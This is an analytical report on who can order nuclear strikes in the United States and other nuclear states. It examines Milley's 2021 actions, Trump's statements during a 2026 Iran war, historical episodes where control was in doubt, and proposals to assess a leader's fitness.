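On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. She wrote to fellow Democrats that day that they had discussed how to prevent "an unstable president" from starting a war or ordering a nuclear strike. Her letter is the strongest evidence, since she wrote it within hours of the call.

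Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported the rest in *Peril*, published that September. In their account, Pelosi called Trump crazy and Milley said he agreed with her on everything. Milley then gathered the senior officers who ran the Pentagon's command centre. He told them to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, and reminded them that the procedure included him. He had each officer confirm this aloud, and considered their answers an oath.

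Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021 that he had explained to Pelosi that only the president could order a launch, but that other people would be involved in carrying it out. Milley said he had also told her he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He described the meeting as a short refresher on procedures his staff practised every day. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command, and said he had told Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense, about Pelosi's call.

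Both versions include the meeting and the reminder, but they differ over what the reminder meant. The chairman normally joins the conference call before a launch, so Milley was correct to tell officers to include him. But if the officers understood that no order was valid without him, he had given himself a veto the law does not provide. If they understood only that they should telephone him, he had done little more than restate existing procedure. The sources are not fully independent, because Milley confirmed to the senators that he had talked to Woodward.

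*Peril* also described two calls Milley made to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. American intelligence suggested that China's leaders feared an American attack. Milley assured Li that none was coming, and in the first call he said he would call Li beforehand if the United States did attack.

Trump called this treason, and Senator Marco Rubio urged President Joe Biden to dismiss Milley. Miller said he had never authorised the January call. Alexander Vindman, a retired army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. Milley replied that both calls were routine, that he had coordinated them with the defense secretaries' offices, and that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China. Miller's denial and Milley's account may both be true if Miller's staff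 knew about the January call and Miller did not.

Calming a frightened nuclear power is a sensible way to prevent a war that starts by mistake, but promising an opponent advance warning of an attack is harder to defend. If Trump had decided on a surprise attack, a general would have been offering to reveal it. Otherwise, the promise added little to the assurance.

### Threats and fears in the Iran war

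On 28 February 2026 Trump, in his second term, went to war alongside Israel against Iran. Weaver's worry about a president who is "erratic in a war" applies more directly now than it did in 2017.

On 7 April Trump wrote on social media that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran refused to make a deal and open the Strait of Hormuz. *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026) reports that many people, including Pope Leo XIV, criticized the threat, and that people feared Trump was considering nuclear strikes. Trump named no weapon in that threat, and he might have meant large-scale bombing of Iran's cities or power supply. Later that day he announced a two-week cease-fire and said the two sides had settled almost everything, but they had not, and talks in Pakistan a few days later ended without a deal.

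On 23 April a reporter asked Trump directly whether he would use a nuclear weapon. Trump called it a stupid question because the United States had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means (Landers and Finnegan, 2026, *Trump says he won't use nuclear weapons in Iran*). He added that nobody should ever be allowed to use one. *Trump says US will not use nuclear weapon in Iran war* (Hunnicutt and Shakil, 2026) also quotes him as saying that American forces could knock out anything Iran had rebuilt during the cease-fire in about a day.

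That same week, a rumour spread online that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes during a White House meeting on Iran and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped him. It came from Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, who made the claim on a podcast and offered nothing that anyone could check. The White House called it false, and IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* found no official confirmation or independent evidence.

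The fear returned in August. The Pentagon was drafting a strategy to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are lower-yield weapons meant for military targets, according to *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons Use* (DeCamp, 2026). A week later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman and former ally of Trump, claimed to know that officials were discussing the use of nuclear weapons against Iran. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had also broken with Trump, said that any president who actively considered using nuclear weapons first should be removed. A Chinese news report, *美国考虑对伊朗使用核武器？* (凤凰网, 2026), includes both statements and Trump's answer of 31 August, when he again ruled out a nuclear strike. In the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against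 Iran*, he says he had already defeated Iran and asks why he would use a nuclear weapon "on top of them".

In an interview on 15 October, Trump said the United States might have to attack Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Iran's main enrichment plant. "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," he said, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Even so, more than 200 organisations asked Congress at the end of the month to prevent a nuclear attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

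On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, Carlson wrote that the administration, under pressure from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, might be "within days" of a nuclear strike on the mountain. He offered no evidence beyond unnamed informants. The post had more than 48 million views by the next day, according to *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot* (Cole, 2026). On the day of the post, Trump told a rally in Iowa that "at some point we're going to have to give them the hammer", which Cole took to mean further strikes. The White House said Carlson had no insight into military planning or the president's thinking.

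Two parts of Carlson's claim had some basis, the depth of the site and the Pentagon's review of limited nuclear options. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, cites estimates that the site's core may be 100 metres down, where even the largest conventional American bombs would struggle to destroy it. Trump's usual reason for ruling out nuclear weapons was that conventional ones had done the job, which is weakest for a target they can't reach. The Pentagon's review had been under way since March, but Zommer (2026), in *דיווח*, a report for an Israeli news site, notes that it did not mention Iran.

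The rest of the case for a strike was poor. Experts told Cook that a nuclear attack was very unlikely. A strike would probably not eliminate Iran's programme or its stock of enriched uranium, and Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, called the idea "catastrophically stupid". William Alberque, a former head of NATO's non-proliferation centre, expected a strike to push South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and perhaps Japan towards getting their own weapons. If they got them, more leaders would be able to order a nuclear attack.

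Carlson's informants had said that Trump would decide by 7 November, but the date passed without a nuclear strike. Later that month the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a House-passed resolution to curb the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. The vote was about the war as a whole, so it is a poor measure of how senators viewed nuclear use. In December the United States and Iran were still in a diplomatic stalemate, the subject of the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

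Trump had by then publicly ruled out using nuclear weapons at least three times, and nothing on the public record shows that he prepared to use them. His statements are evidence of his intentions, but they could not reassure people who already distrusted him, because a president with sole authority to order a nuclear strike can change his mind without asking anyone.

### No known refusal

No legal procedure existed for blocking a president's nuclear order, so worried officials improvised. Schlesinger reportedly asked commanders to check with him, Haig and Weinberger argued with each other, and Milley reminded duty officers to call him. Knight-Boyle notes that the president's authority rests largely on policy tradition, backed by his constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The attempts to limit that authority had an even weaker basis and mostly consisted of one official talking to a few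 others.

There is no confirmed case of anyone refusing an American president's order for a nuclear strike. Carver's story about 1969 and Johnson's about 2026 would count, but both are unsupported. This is mostly good news, since it suggests that presidents have not given such orders. But it also means there are no observations from which to estimate the last factor in the earlier calculation, the chance that nothing stops the order, so the 50% used in that example could as easily have been 10% or 90%.

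These cases give some reason to expect resistance, because senior officials acted when they were frightened, even at the risk of their careers. But Schlesinger had weeks to watch Nixon decline, and Milley acted two days after a riot that the whole country had seen. A president who lost his judgement suddenly, or only in private, would give the people around him much less warning. Such precautions also depend on who holds the job, and a president who knows what Schlesinger and Milley did can appoint people who would not do the same.

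## Who can order a launch in the other nuclear states, and has control ever slipped?

Researchers have to piece together the launch rules of the eight nuclear states other than the United States from laws, memoirs and interviews. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) examines who may order a strike in each state, how the order reaches the forces and who takes over if the leader cannot act. The table draws mainly on this study and adds later changes in Pakistan and North Korea.

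| State | Who may order a strike | Who else takes part | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the order; sources disagree on whether they can block it | Clear on authority, disputed on procedure |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials check that the order is genuine | Good, with one dispute |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a code | Good on authority, thinner on procedure |
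| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Other party leaders might have a say | Poor |
| India | Political Council, where the prime minister has the final decision | National security adviser probably passes on the order | Fair |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Ministers and military chiefs decide together | Good on the formal rules, poor on who really decides |
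| Israel | Prime minister, probably with the defence minister | Perhaps the military chief | Very poor |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Nobody has to agree, but Kim may delegate | Clear on the law, very poor on practice |

### Britain and France

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two senior officials, one civilian and one military, check that the order is genuine. The historian Peter Hennessy thought the chief of the defence staff, who heads the armed forces, also had to agree and add his own codes. Former officials strongly denied this to Lewis and Tertrais. If those former officials are right, ministers and generals can advise the prime minister but have no veto.

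All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, whose crews can fire without a code from outside. Each prime minister writes four letters of last resort, one for each submarine's commander, to be read if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials have offered past prime ministers four options: retaliate, hold fire, let the commander decide, or put the submarine under an ally's command. The letters allow Britain to retaliate even if the prime minister is dead, so there is less pressure to decide within minutes. But a choice the prime minister made alone, perhaps years earlier, could settle whether Britain strikes back.

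The French president does not have to consult anyone either. The general who heads the president's personal military staff reportedly enters a code to confirm the order. A separate chain of gendarmes then checks that the forces do exactly what the president ordered. Like the American checks, these test whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. France's early arrangements were much simpler. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), President Charles de Gaulle thought his commanders would know an order was his by recognising his voice.

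### Russia's three briefcases

Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president. But there are reportedly three briefcases, called Chegets, for sending the authorisation. The president has one, the defence minister has another and the chief of the General Staff probably has the third.

Experts disagree about what this means. Some say that all three officials have to agree, along with one of the commanders of the nuclear forces. Sokolski and Tertrais report that most informed sources think any one of the three could launch a strike, and that the system does not technically need the president. Suppose each official had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without good reason in a given year. The yearly risk would be about three in a thousand if any one of them could launch alone, and one in a billion if all three had to agree and decided independently. They would not be fully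 independent, though, since the president appoints the other two and all three would be hearing the same reports.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a slower procedure than the briefcases suggest:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and a duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, probably with all three officials.
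2. If they agree, they use the briefcases to send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible to send them one.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Only then would the leaders send a launch order.

This is the Soviet procedure, and Podvig thinks its basic features have probably survived. He is almost certain that the Soviet leader did not have sole authority, though there is no reliable information on who had to join the call. Russia's 2024 doctrine also allows a nuclear response to reliable data about a massive air or missile attack, which could mean launching before anything explodes.

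Soviet engineers also built a backup system, Perimeter, in case an attack killed the leadership. Officers at a reserve command post could order a launch if the preliminary command had gone out, nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leaders was lost. Podvig concludes that the system never operated automatically, although Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic version and popular accounts describe a "Dead Hand" that fires by itself.

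All of this was designed for retaliation, so it is a much poorer guide to what would happen if a Russian president wanted to use a nuclear weapon first, with no alarm to start the conference call.

### Committees in China, India and Israel

In China, nuclear orders come from the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces. When Lewis and Tertrais wrote, it had seven members, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, was the only civilian. They thought he would probably make the decision alone, though he might consult the party's top committee if there was time. Xi has since purged most of the commission's generals, and the remaining members seem unlikely to overrule him.

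India's Political Council, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, is officially the only body that can authorise nuclear use. But the armed forces' 2017 doctrine gives the ultimate decision "solely" to the prime minister. The order probably goes through the national security adviser, and the political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the prime minister might be unable to release the weapons without the adviser. This could slow a rash order, although the prime minister chooses the adviser.

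Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes no rules for their use. Arrangements from 1967 apparently required a second person besides the prime minister, probably the defence minister, to approve their use. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the army chief also had to agree, but nobody has confirmed this. The prime minister has often been defence minister too, and it is unclear what happens in that case.

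### Pakistan's army chief

Pakistan has the most collective system on paper. Under a 2010 law, the National Command Authority consisted of the prime minister, four other ministers and four military chiefs. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the body that manages the arsenal for years, said members would try to agree and, if they couldn't, decide by majority vote.

Lewis and Tertrais think the generals would decide in practice because they have a majority on the committee that handles nuclear use, but they list five civilians and five officers as members. The army's influence probably comes more from its political power than from its votes, since it has repeatedly overthrown elected governments.

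In November 2025 the 27th amendment to Pakistan's constitution strengthened the army further. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) explains that a revised Article 243 also makes the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces, which puts him above the heads of the navy and air force. The amendment also abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which officers from any of the three services could hold. According to South Asian Voices, the chairman's nuclear duties go to a new commander of the National Strategic Command. Himal Southasian says this commander will be an army officer, and the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) says he reports through the army's chain of command.

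Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) warns that Munir will have full command of the organisation that manages the nuclear stockpile. An Asia Times article calls the change "organizational housekeeping", because civilians remain at the top and the prime minister appoints the new commander.

The article is right about who may legally authorise a strike, but the prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation. A prime minister would still need the army's cooperation to launch, while an army chief acting without the prime minister's consent would face fewer people from outside the army who could stop him. Much of this may have been true before 2025, since Himal Southasian describes the amendment as formalising unofficial practice.

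### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea adopted its current nuclear law on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013, according to APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, found that the law clarified command of the weapons but left the basic strategy the same. The law gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command". If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately".

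"Automatically" could mean that a machine fires the missiles or that officers have standing orders to fire. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes the analyst Ankit Panda, who thinks a senior official might be assigned to authorise strikes if Kim is killed. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built an automatic system.

In May 2026 the South Korean government released North Korea's revised constitution. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and allows him to delegate their use to a nuclear command body. The English translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* contains no clause on automatic retaliation, although some newspapers presented it as a new constitutional rule, including The News in *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed*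 (2026).

38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that this only puts existing plans in writing. It also notes that North Korea's parliament can no longer remove the chairman from office. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that delegation is meant to make killing Kim less attractive to an enemy and to keep more widely scattered nuclear forces usable.

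The danger is that officers who lost contact with Kim during a war might wrongly conclude that he was dead. While he is alive and in contact, nobody can legally refuse his order.

### The test in Algeria, April 1961

These rules depend on everyone knowing who is in charge. On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a revolt in Algiers to stop de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. At Reggane, about 1,500 kilometres away in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire* (2022) recounts that the site's leaders received conflicting instructions from Paris and Algiers, and that nobody could be sure which side the soldiers there would take. Someone drove the bomb's plutonium core about 50 kilometres to the firing range in a Citroën 2CV, a small family car.

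The scientists set off the device on 25 April, despite poor weather, as the revolt was failing. The explosion was equivalent to less than one kiloton of TNT, though they had expected six to 18. In a popular version of the story, they rushed the test to keep the bomb from the rebels, and some writers added that they had deliberately weakened it.

Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the story to a two-page account from 1968 by Donald Brennan, who relied largely on one participant, "Dr. X". According to the website Cockpit DZ, Yves Rocard, a physicist in the French programme, also recalled that the test was meant to rid the site of any atomic bomb. Tertrais later investigated the episode using historical sources and interviews with former officials. He agreed that the timing was partly political, and thought de Gaulle also wanted to show he was still in control. But he found no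 evidence that the scientists had weakened the device or that the rebels seriously meant to seize it.

Rocard and Tertrais could both be right, since officials may have feared that the rebels would seize the device even if the rebels never planned to. The device was built for a test tower, so the rebels could hardly have used it as a weapon, but they could have bargained with it.

### China's nuclear bases in the Cultural Revolution

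China had been a nuclear power for less than two years when Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution in 1966, setting young radicals against officials and experts. Sokolski and Tertrais report that by September two factions had split the main nuclear research centre. Wang Enmao, the party leader of Xinjiang, is believed to have hinted around December that he might seize the Lop Nor nuclear test site in his region. The missile force, founded that year, was full of power struggles. A test in December 1967 seems to have partly failed because it was rushed.

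The most dangerous event was a test in October 1966, when a missile carried a live nuclear warhead over populated areas before exploding at Lop Nor. Some people thought radicals in the missile force had acted without permission. But other accounts say that Premier Zhou Enlai approved the test and that Nie Rongzhen, the head of the weapons programme, supervised the launch in person. A reckless but authorised test seems more likely than a rogue launch.

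Mao had caused the disorder himself. Nobody overthrew him, and he may have been thinking clearly about how to defeat his rivals, but his campaign still weakened control over China's nuclear weapons.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined the Soviet president to his holiday home in Crimea and cut his telephone lines. The officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase also lost their link to Moscow, and they flew back there with the case the next day. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had a second briefcase. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose loyalties were unclear, had the third. For about three days, Gorbachev was still the legal leader but could not have taken part in a nuclear decision.

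The danger depended on how many briefcases a launch required, which is disputed. If one was enough, Yazov could have started a launch, but if all three officials had to agree, the coup might have left nobody able to order one. Podvig's account suggests that the forces could not have fired without a preliminary command, but it doesn't settle whether the General Staff would have accepted one from Yazov. The most effective safeguard may have been an informal agreement, reportedly made by the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force, to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters.

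The plotters wanted to hold the Soviet Union together and showed no sign of wanting to use nuclear weapons before their coup collapsed on 21 August. But they had put Gennady Yanayev, the vice president, in Gorbachev's place, and his hands shook visibly at a press conference televised around the world. Several people who dealt with the plotters later said that he and others had been drinking heavily.

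### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had warned other governments weeks earlier, but the message apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

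Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered this one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Others doubt that the alarm went that far, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it to distract from his unpopular war in Chechnya.

The alarm was serious, but, as the sceptics argue, there is little reason to think that Russia was minutes from launching. Under the procedure that Podvig describes, Yeltsin and his advisers would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, even if they had sent the preliminary command. Soviet planners thought their leaders might not retaliate even for a single detonation, which could be an accident. The rocket was also alone, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, far from Russia, less than half an hour after its launch.

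Yeltsin's health makes the episode more worrying. Four months earlier, he had failed to get off his plane at Shannon airport, where the Irish prime minister was waiting. Many people assumed he was drunk, though his aides blamed exhaustion and his daughter later said he had been ill. Nobody has shown that he was impaired on the day of the rocket. If he had been, the outcome could have depended on whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had a real say in the decision.

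### Do committees restrain a leader?

Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when several people share the decision to launch. They suggest that all nuclear states might adopt some form of deliberation, since very few face a real risk of losing their whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Both points weaken the usual defence of sole authority, but they do not prove that a committee would stop a bad order.

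A committee can stop a leader only if its members dare to refuse. Xi's generals and India's national security adviser owe their positions to the leader they would have to refuse. Ministers in an Israeli coalition often lead their own parties, so they may be freer to object. Pakistan's generals are independent of the prime minister, but that also makes them harder for a prime minister to control.

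The best example of deliberation comes from Israel. On 7 October 1973, the second day of a war that was going badly, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to allow preparations for a nuclear demonstration. Two other ministers objected, and Meir told Dayan to forget it. The account is second-hand, from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide who was waiting outside the room and heard it from one of the ministers. In it, a cautious prime minister rejects an alarmed minister's idea, so it doesn't show that ministers could stop a reckless prime minister.

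The Soviet Union is a less direct example. Three of its leaders died in office after long illnesses between November 1982 and March 1985, during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. If Podvig is right that none of them had sole authority, shared control may have made their illnesses less dangerous, but it could also have slowed a response to a real attack. Nothing public shows that any of the three tried to order a launch.

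### Coups, succession and a leader's state of mind

Political upheaval put control in doubt in three of the four episodes. Only the Norwegian rocket episode gives much reason to question a leader's fitness, and even there the main problem was a mistaken warning. Judging by these episodes, a coup or a disputed succession looks like a more common danger outside the United States than an unfit leader.

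The comparison is biased, however, because coups are public, while a leader's breakdown may stay secret for decades, especially in China or North Korea. Evidence about plotters is also unreliable. Henry Sokolski, who edited the study with Tertrais, points out that people involved in these crises may have reasons to embellish or lie about their intentions.

Coups may also be less likely to end in a nuclear strike than their frequency suggests. The rebels in Algiers and the plotters in Moscow wanted to govern, and using a nuclear weapon would hardly have helped them do that. The greater risk may be confusion over whose orders count. Sokolski and Tertrais report that as the Soviet Union fell apart, somebody fired at a crowd trying to rush a plane that was moving nuclear weapons to a safer place.

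Some states have no settled rule for who would take over. Lewis and Tertrais know of no Chinese procedure for replacing a leader who suddenly could not act, and they expect such a loss would cause a succession crisis. In North Korea, Kim Jong Il's son did not become supreme commander until about a week after his father's death in 2011. In Russia, the prime minister takes over temporarily. Yeltsin used this rule in November 1996, when he handed his powers and the nuclear briefcase to Viktor Chernomyrdin for about a day during heart surgery.

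The two dangers can occur together. A coup can give nuclear weapons to someone who is frightened, exhausted or drunk, and advisers competing to succeed an ailing leader may be slow to admit how ill he is. A lock might stop a rebellious general from using a captured bomb, but it would be little help if he had taken over the government and the people with the codes accepted him as leader.

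## Could an unfit leader be recognised, disobeyed or removed in time?

Locks cannot stop a recognised leader's order, so somebody has to notice that the leader is unfit, refuse the order or take away the authority to give it. How well this works depends largely on how much time colleagues have. They have hours or days to act if a leader collapses in public, but might have only minutes if a president loses his judgement in private and calls the command centre.

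### Screening the crews but not the leader

The United States screens almost everyone who works with nuclear weapons, but not the president, who can order their use. Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, doctors and commanders check the medical history, drug use and behaviour of launch officers, guards and technicians. Supervisors keep watching them, and colleagues have to report anything worrying. Commanders can suspend people for ordinary reasons, such as taking a strong painkiller after an operation. In the mid-1970s the programme covered nearly 120,000 people and removed about 4% of them each year.

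The programme does not catch every problem. In 2014 the Air Force suspended about 90 launch officers in Montana over cheating in proficiency tests. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drugs.

Presidents face no such check. John F. Kennedy took strong pain medication in office, as Knight-Boyle notes, and a launch officer who did the same would probably have been taken off duty. In October 2020, Donald Trump took dexamethasone for five days while he had COVID-19. The drug is a steroid that can cause confusion and mania, and Quist (2020), in *The Overlooked Threat of Nuclear War*, found it distressing that Trump did not hand his powers to the vice president while taking it. There is no public evidence that the drug affected Trump's judgement, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it did.

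### Illness in office

Herbert Abrams, a Stanford University radiologist, studied how strokes, dementia, surgery and medication could impair a leader during a nuclear crisis. In *The President Has Been Shot* (1992), he argued that Vice President Bush should have formally taken over after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981. Reagan's staff had wanted the public to believe he was still in command.

A British case is more troubling because the concealment lasted much longer. Winston Churchill had a serious stroke in June 1953, eight months after Britain's first nuclear test and a few months before its air force received a usable bomb. The people closest to him recognised his condition at once but had strong reasons to hide it. His likely successor, Anthony Eden, was recovering from surgery in Boston. Churchill's doctors drafted a bulletin that mentioned his brain, but senior colleagues replaced it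 with a statement that he needed rest, and friendly newspaper owners kept quiet.

Mental illness is harder to count. In 2006 the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson and two colleagues at Duke University studied biographical material on the 37 US presidents up to 1974. They judged that 18 had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives, and that ten had shown signs of one in office. These judgements are shaky because the researchers could not examine the presidents. But if they are even roughly right, a diagnosis is a poor test of fitness, because many of those presidents did the job competently.

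David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, thinks that power can damage a leader's judgement. In 2009, he and Davidson described "hubris syndrome" in the journal *Brain*, listing 14 signs that included contempt for advice, loss of contact with reality and recklessness. The diagnosis required at least three signs, including at least one of five they considered unique to the syndrome. By their count, one American president and four British prime ministers of the previous hundred years met these criteria.

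In Owen's account, hubris syndrome develops after a leader takes power and usually fades after he leaves, so a medical check before an election would miss it. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Owen and Davidson also knew how each leader's story had ended, which makes it easy to label a bold decision hubris or courage according to its outcome. Three of their five leaders controlled nuclear weapons, and none is known to have tried to use one.

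### Diagnosis from a distance

The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule makes it unethical for a psychiatrist to give a professional opinion about someone without an examination and permission, even an opinion that the person is healthy. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, according to the association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*. Goldwater won a defamation suit against the magazine, and the association adopted the rule in 1973.

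The main reasons for the rule are consent and accuracy. According to the association's *APA Calls for End to 'Armchair' Psychiatry*, a proper evaluation involves medical records, a full examination and often information from relatives, and television appearances and tweets cannot replace these. The rule binds only the association's members, and other professions can set their own standards, as Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* explains.

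A critique from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law faults a president of the American Psychiatric Association for repeating the Goldwater Rule instead of justifying it. That criticism may be fair to her, but the association's ethics committee did give reasons. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) makes the better objection that the rule can conflict with a psychiatrist's conscience when a high official seems psychologically unstable. The article also questions whether a diagnosis requires an interview.

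Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey, who wrote that article, were among 36 physicians and mental health professionals who declared on 30 April 2026 that Trump was mentally unfit and that lawful steps to remove him were urgent. Peace and Health Blog's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026) reprints the statement. The signatories had not examined him and said a formal diagnosis was not their role. They listed behaviour they had observed, such as rambling speech, apparent sleepiness at public events, 150 social media posts in one night and threats of violence. Two Democratic senators entered the statement in the Congressional Record, according to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026). AlterNet reported that a White House spokesman dismissed the critics' view as an "armchair diagnosis".

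The Goldwater rule covers any professional opinion, so leaving out a diagnosis does not satisfy it. The statement also exaggerates by describing more than 5,000 American warheads as ready for launch, since that total includes retired ones. Still, some of the behaviour it lists is public, and anyone can assess it. The doctors add the claim that a worsening medical condition causes this behaviour, which they could not confirm without an examination.

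### A panel to examine the president

Two weeks before the doctors' statement, Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make such an examination possible. The 25th Amendment to the Constitution lets Congress create a body to help judge whether a president is able to serve. Congress has never done so, according to *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, published by Raskin's office.

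The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026) would set up a 17-member commission. The leaders of both parties in Congress would choose eight physicians, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials. Those 16 would then elect a chair. If both houses of Congress ordered an examination, the commission would have 72 hours to carry it out and another 72 to report. It would look for physical or mental illness, alcohol or drug use, or any other condition that left the president unable to do the job. The president could refuse to take part, but the commission would consider the refusal.

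The 25th Amendment bill had 50 Democratic co-sponsors but little chance of passing, because Republicans controlled Congress and Trump could veto it. Even if it passed, its commission could not take power from a president without the vice president's agreement, according to Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026). The launch authority bills that members of Congress introduced in 2025 dealt with who must approve a strike, not with the president's health.

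Any panel would make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of leaders are dangerous in a given year, as in the earlier example, and that a panel fails 80% of them but also 5% of the fit leaders. In 1,000 yearly examinations, it would fail 40 of the 50 dangerous leaders and about 48 of the 950 fit ones, so more than half of those it failed would be fit. The military can tolerate wrongly failing an officer because another can take the shift, but wrongly failing a leader could overturn an election.

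Raskin's design reduces this problem, because Congress would order an examination only after something had caused alarm. For the same reason, it would not catch a breakdown that nobody had noticed.

### The psychology of a president at war

In May 2026, three months into the Iran war, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott published *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. A "nuclear escape" seems to mean a president using a nuclear strike to get out of a war that is going badly. Slovic and McDermott warned that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons, and they wanted military and civilian leaders to treat the war as a time of increased nuclear risk.

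The experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) test several of the mechanisms behind this kind of warning. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary ground war against Iran that the United States was expected to win, then chose between continuing it and dropping a nuclear bomb that would end it sooner. The researchers varied the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000, or left them out, and told people the bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

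Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected American deaths rose. Using them to save 8,000 soldiers won more support when it cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000. Participants later saw both bombs side by side, and the researchers found that such comparisons can make the smaller strike seem like a lesser evil, even to people appalled by it. The Black Book might affect a president in the same way, since a small strike could look moderate on a list that includes enormous ones.

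The first two results fit prospect theory, a model of choice in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. The model also implies that people gamble to avoid a certain loss, so a leader can take a terrible gamble without being ill. Suppose a leader can accept a loss of 50 or order a strike that ends in either no loss or a loss of 100. If he weighs losses by their actual size, he should not strike when the chance of the larger loss is above 50%. If he feels them as, for illustration, their square roots, the certain loss feels like 7.1 and the larger one like 10, so he will strike unless the chance of the larger loss is above 71%.

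Support for a strike was also higher among people with what the researchers call punitive attitudes. They measured these with eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, belief in Hell, abortion, gun rights and border control. This is the weakest part of the study as a guide to a leader's psychology, because the scale may partly measure politics. About 68% of Republicans scored high, compared with 8% of Democrats.

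Another reason for caution is that the participants were members of the public taking a paid survey, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. A president would hear about retaliation, the law and allies, and would have to live with having killed those people. The biases are also common, so they don't show that one president is more dangerous than another. Applying them to Trump requires judging his personality from a distance, which is also the weakness of the doctors' statement.

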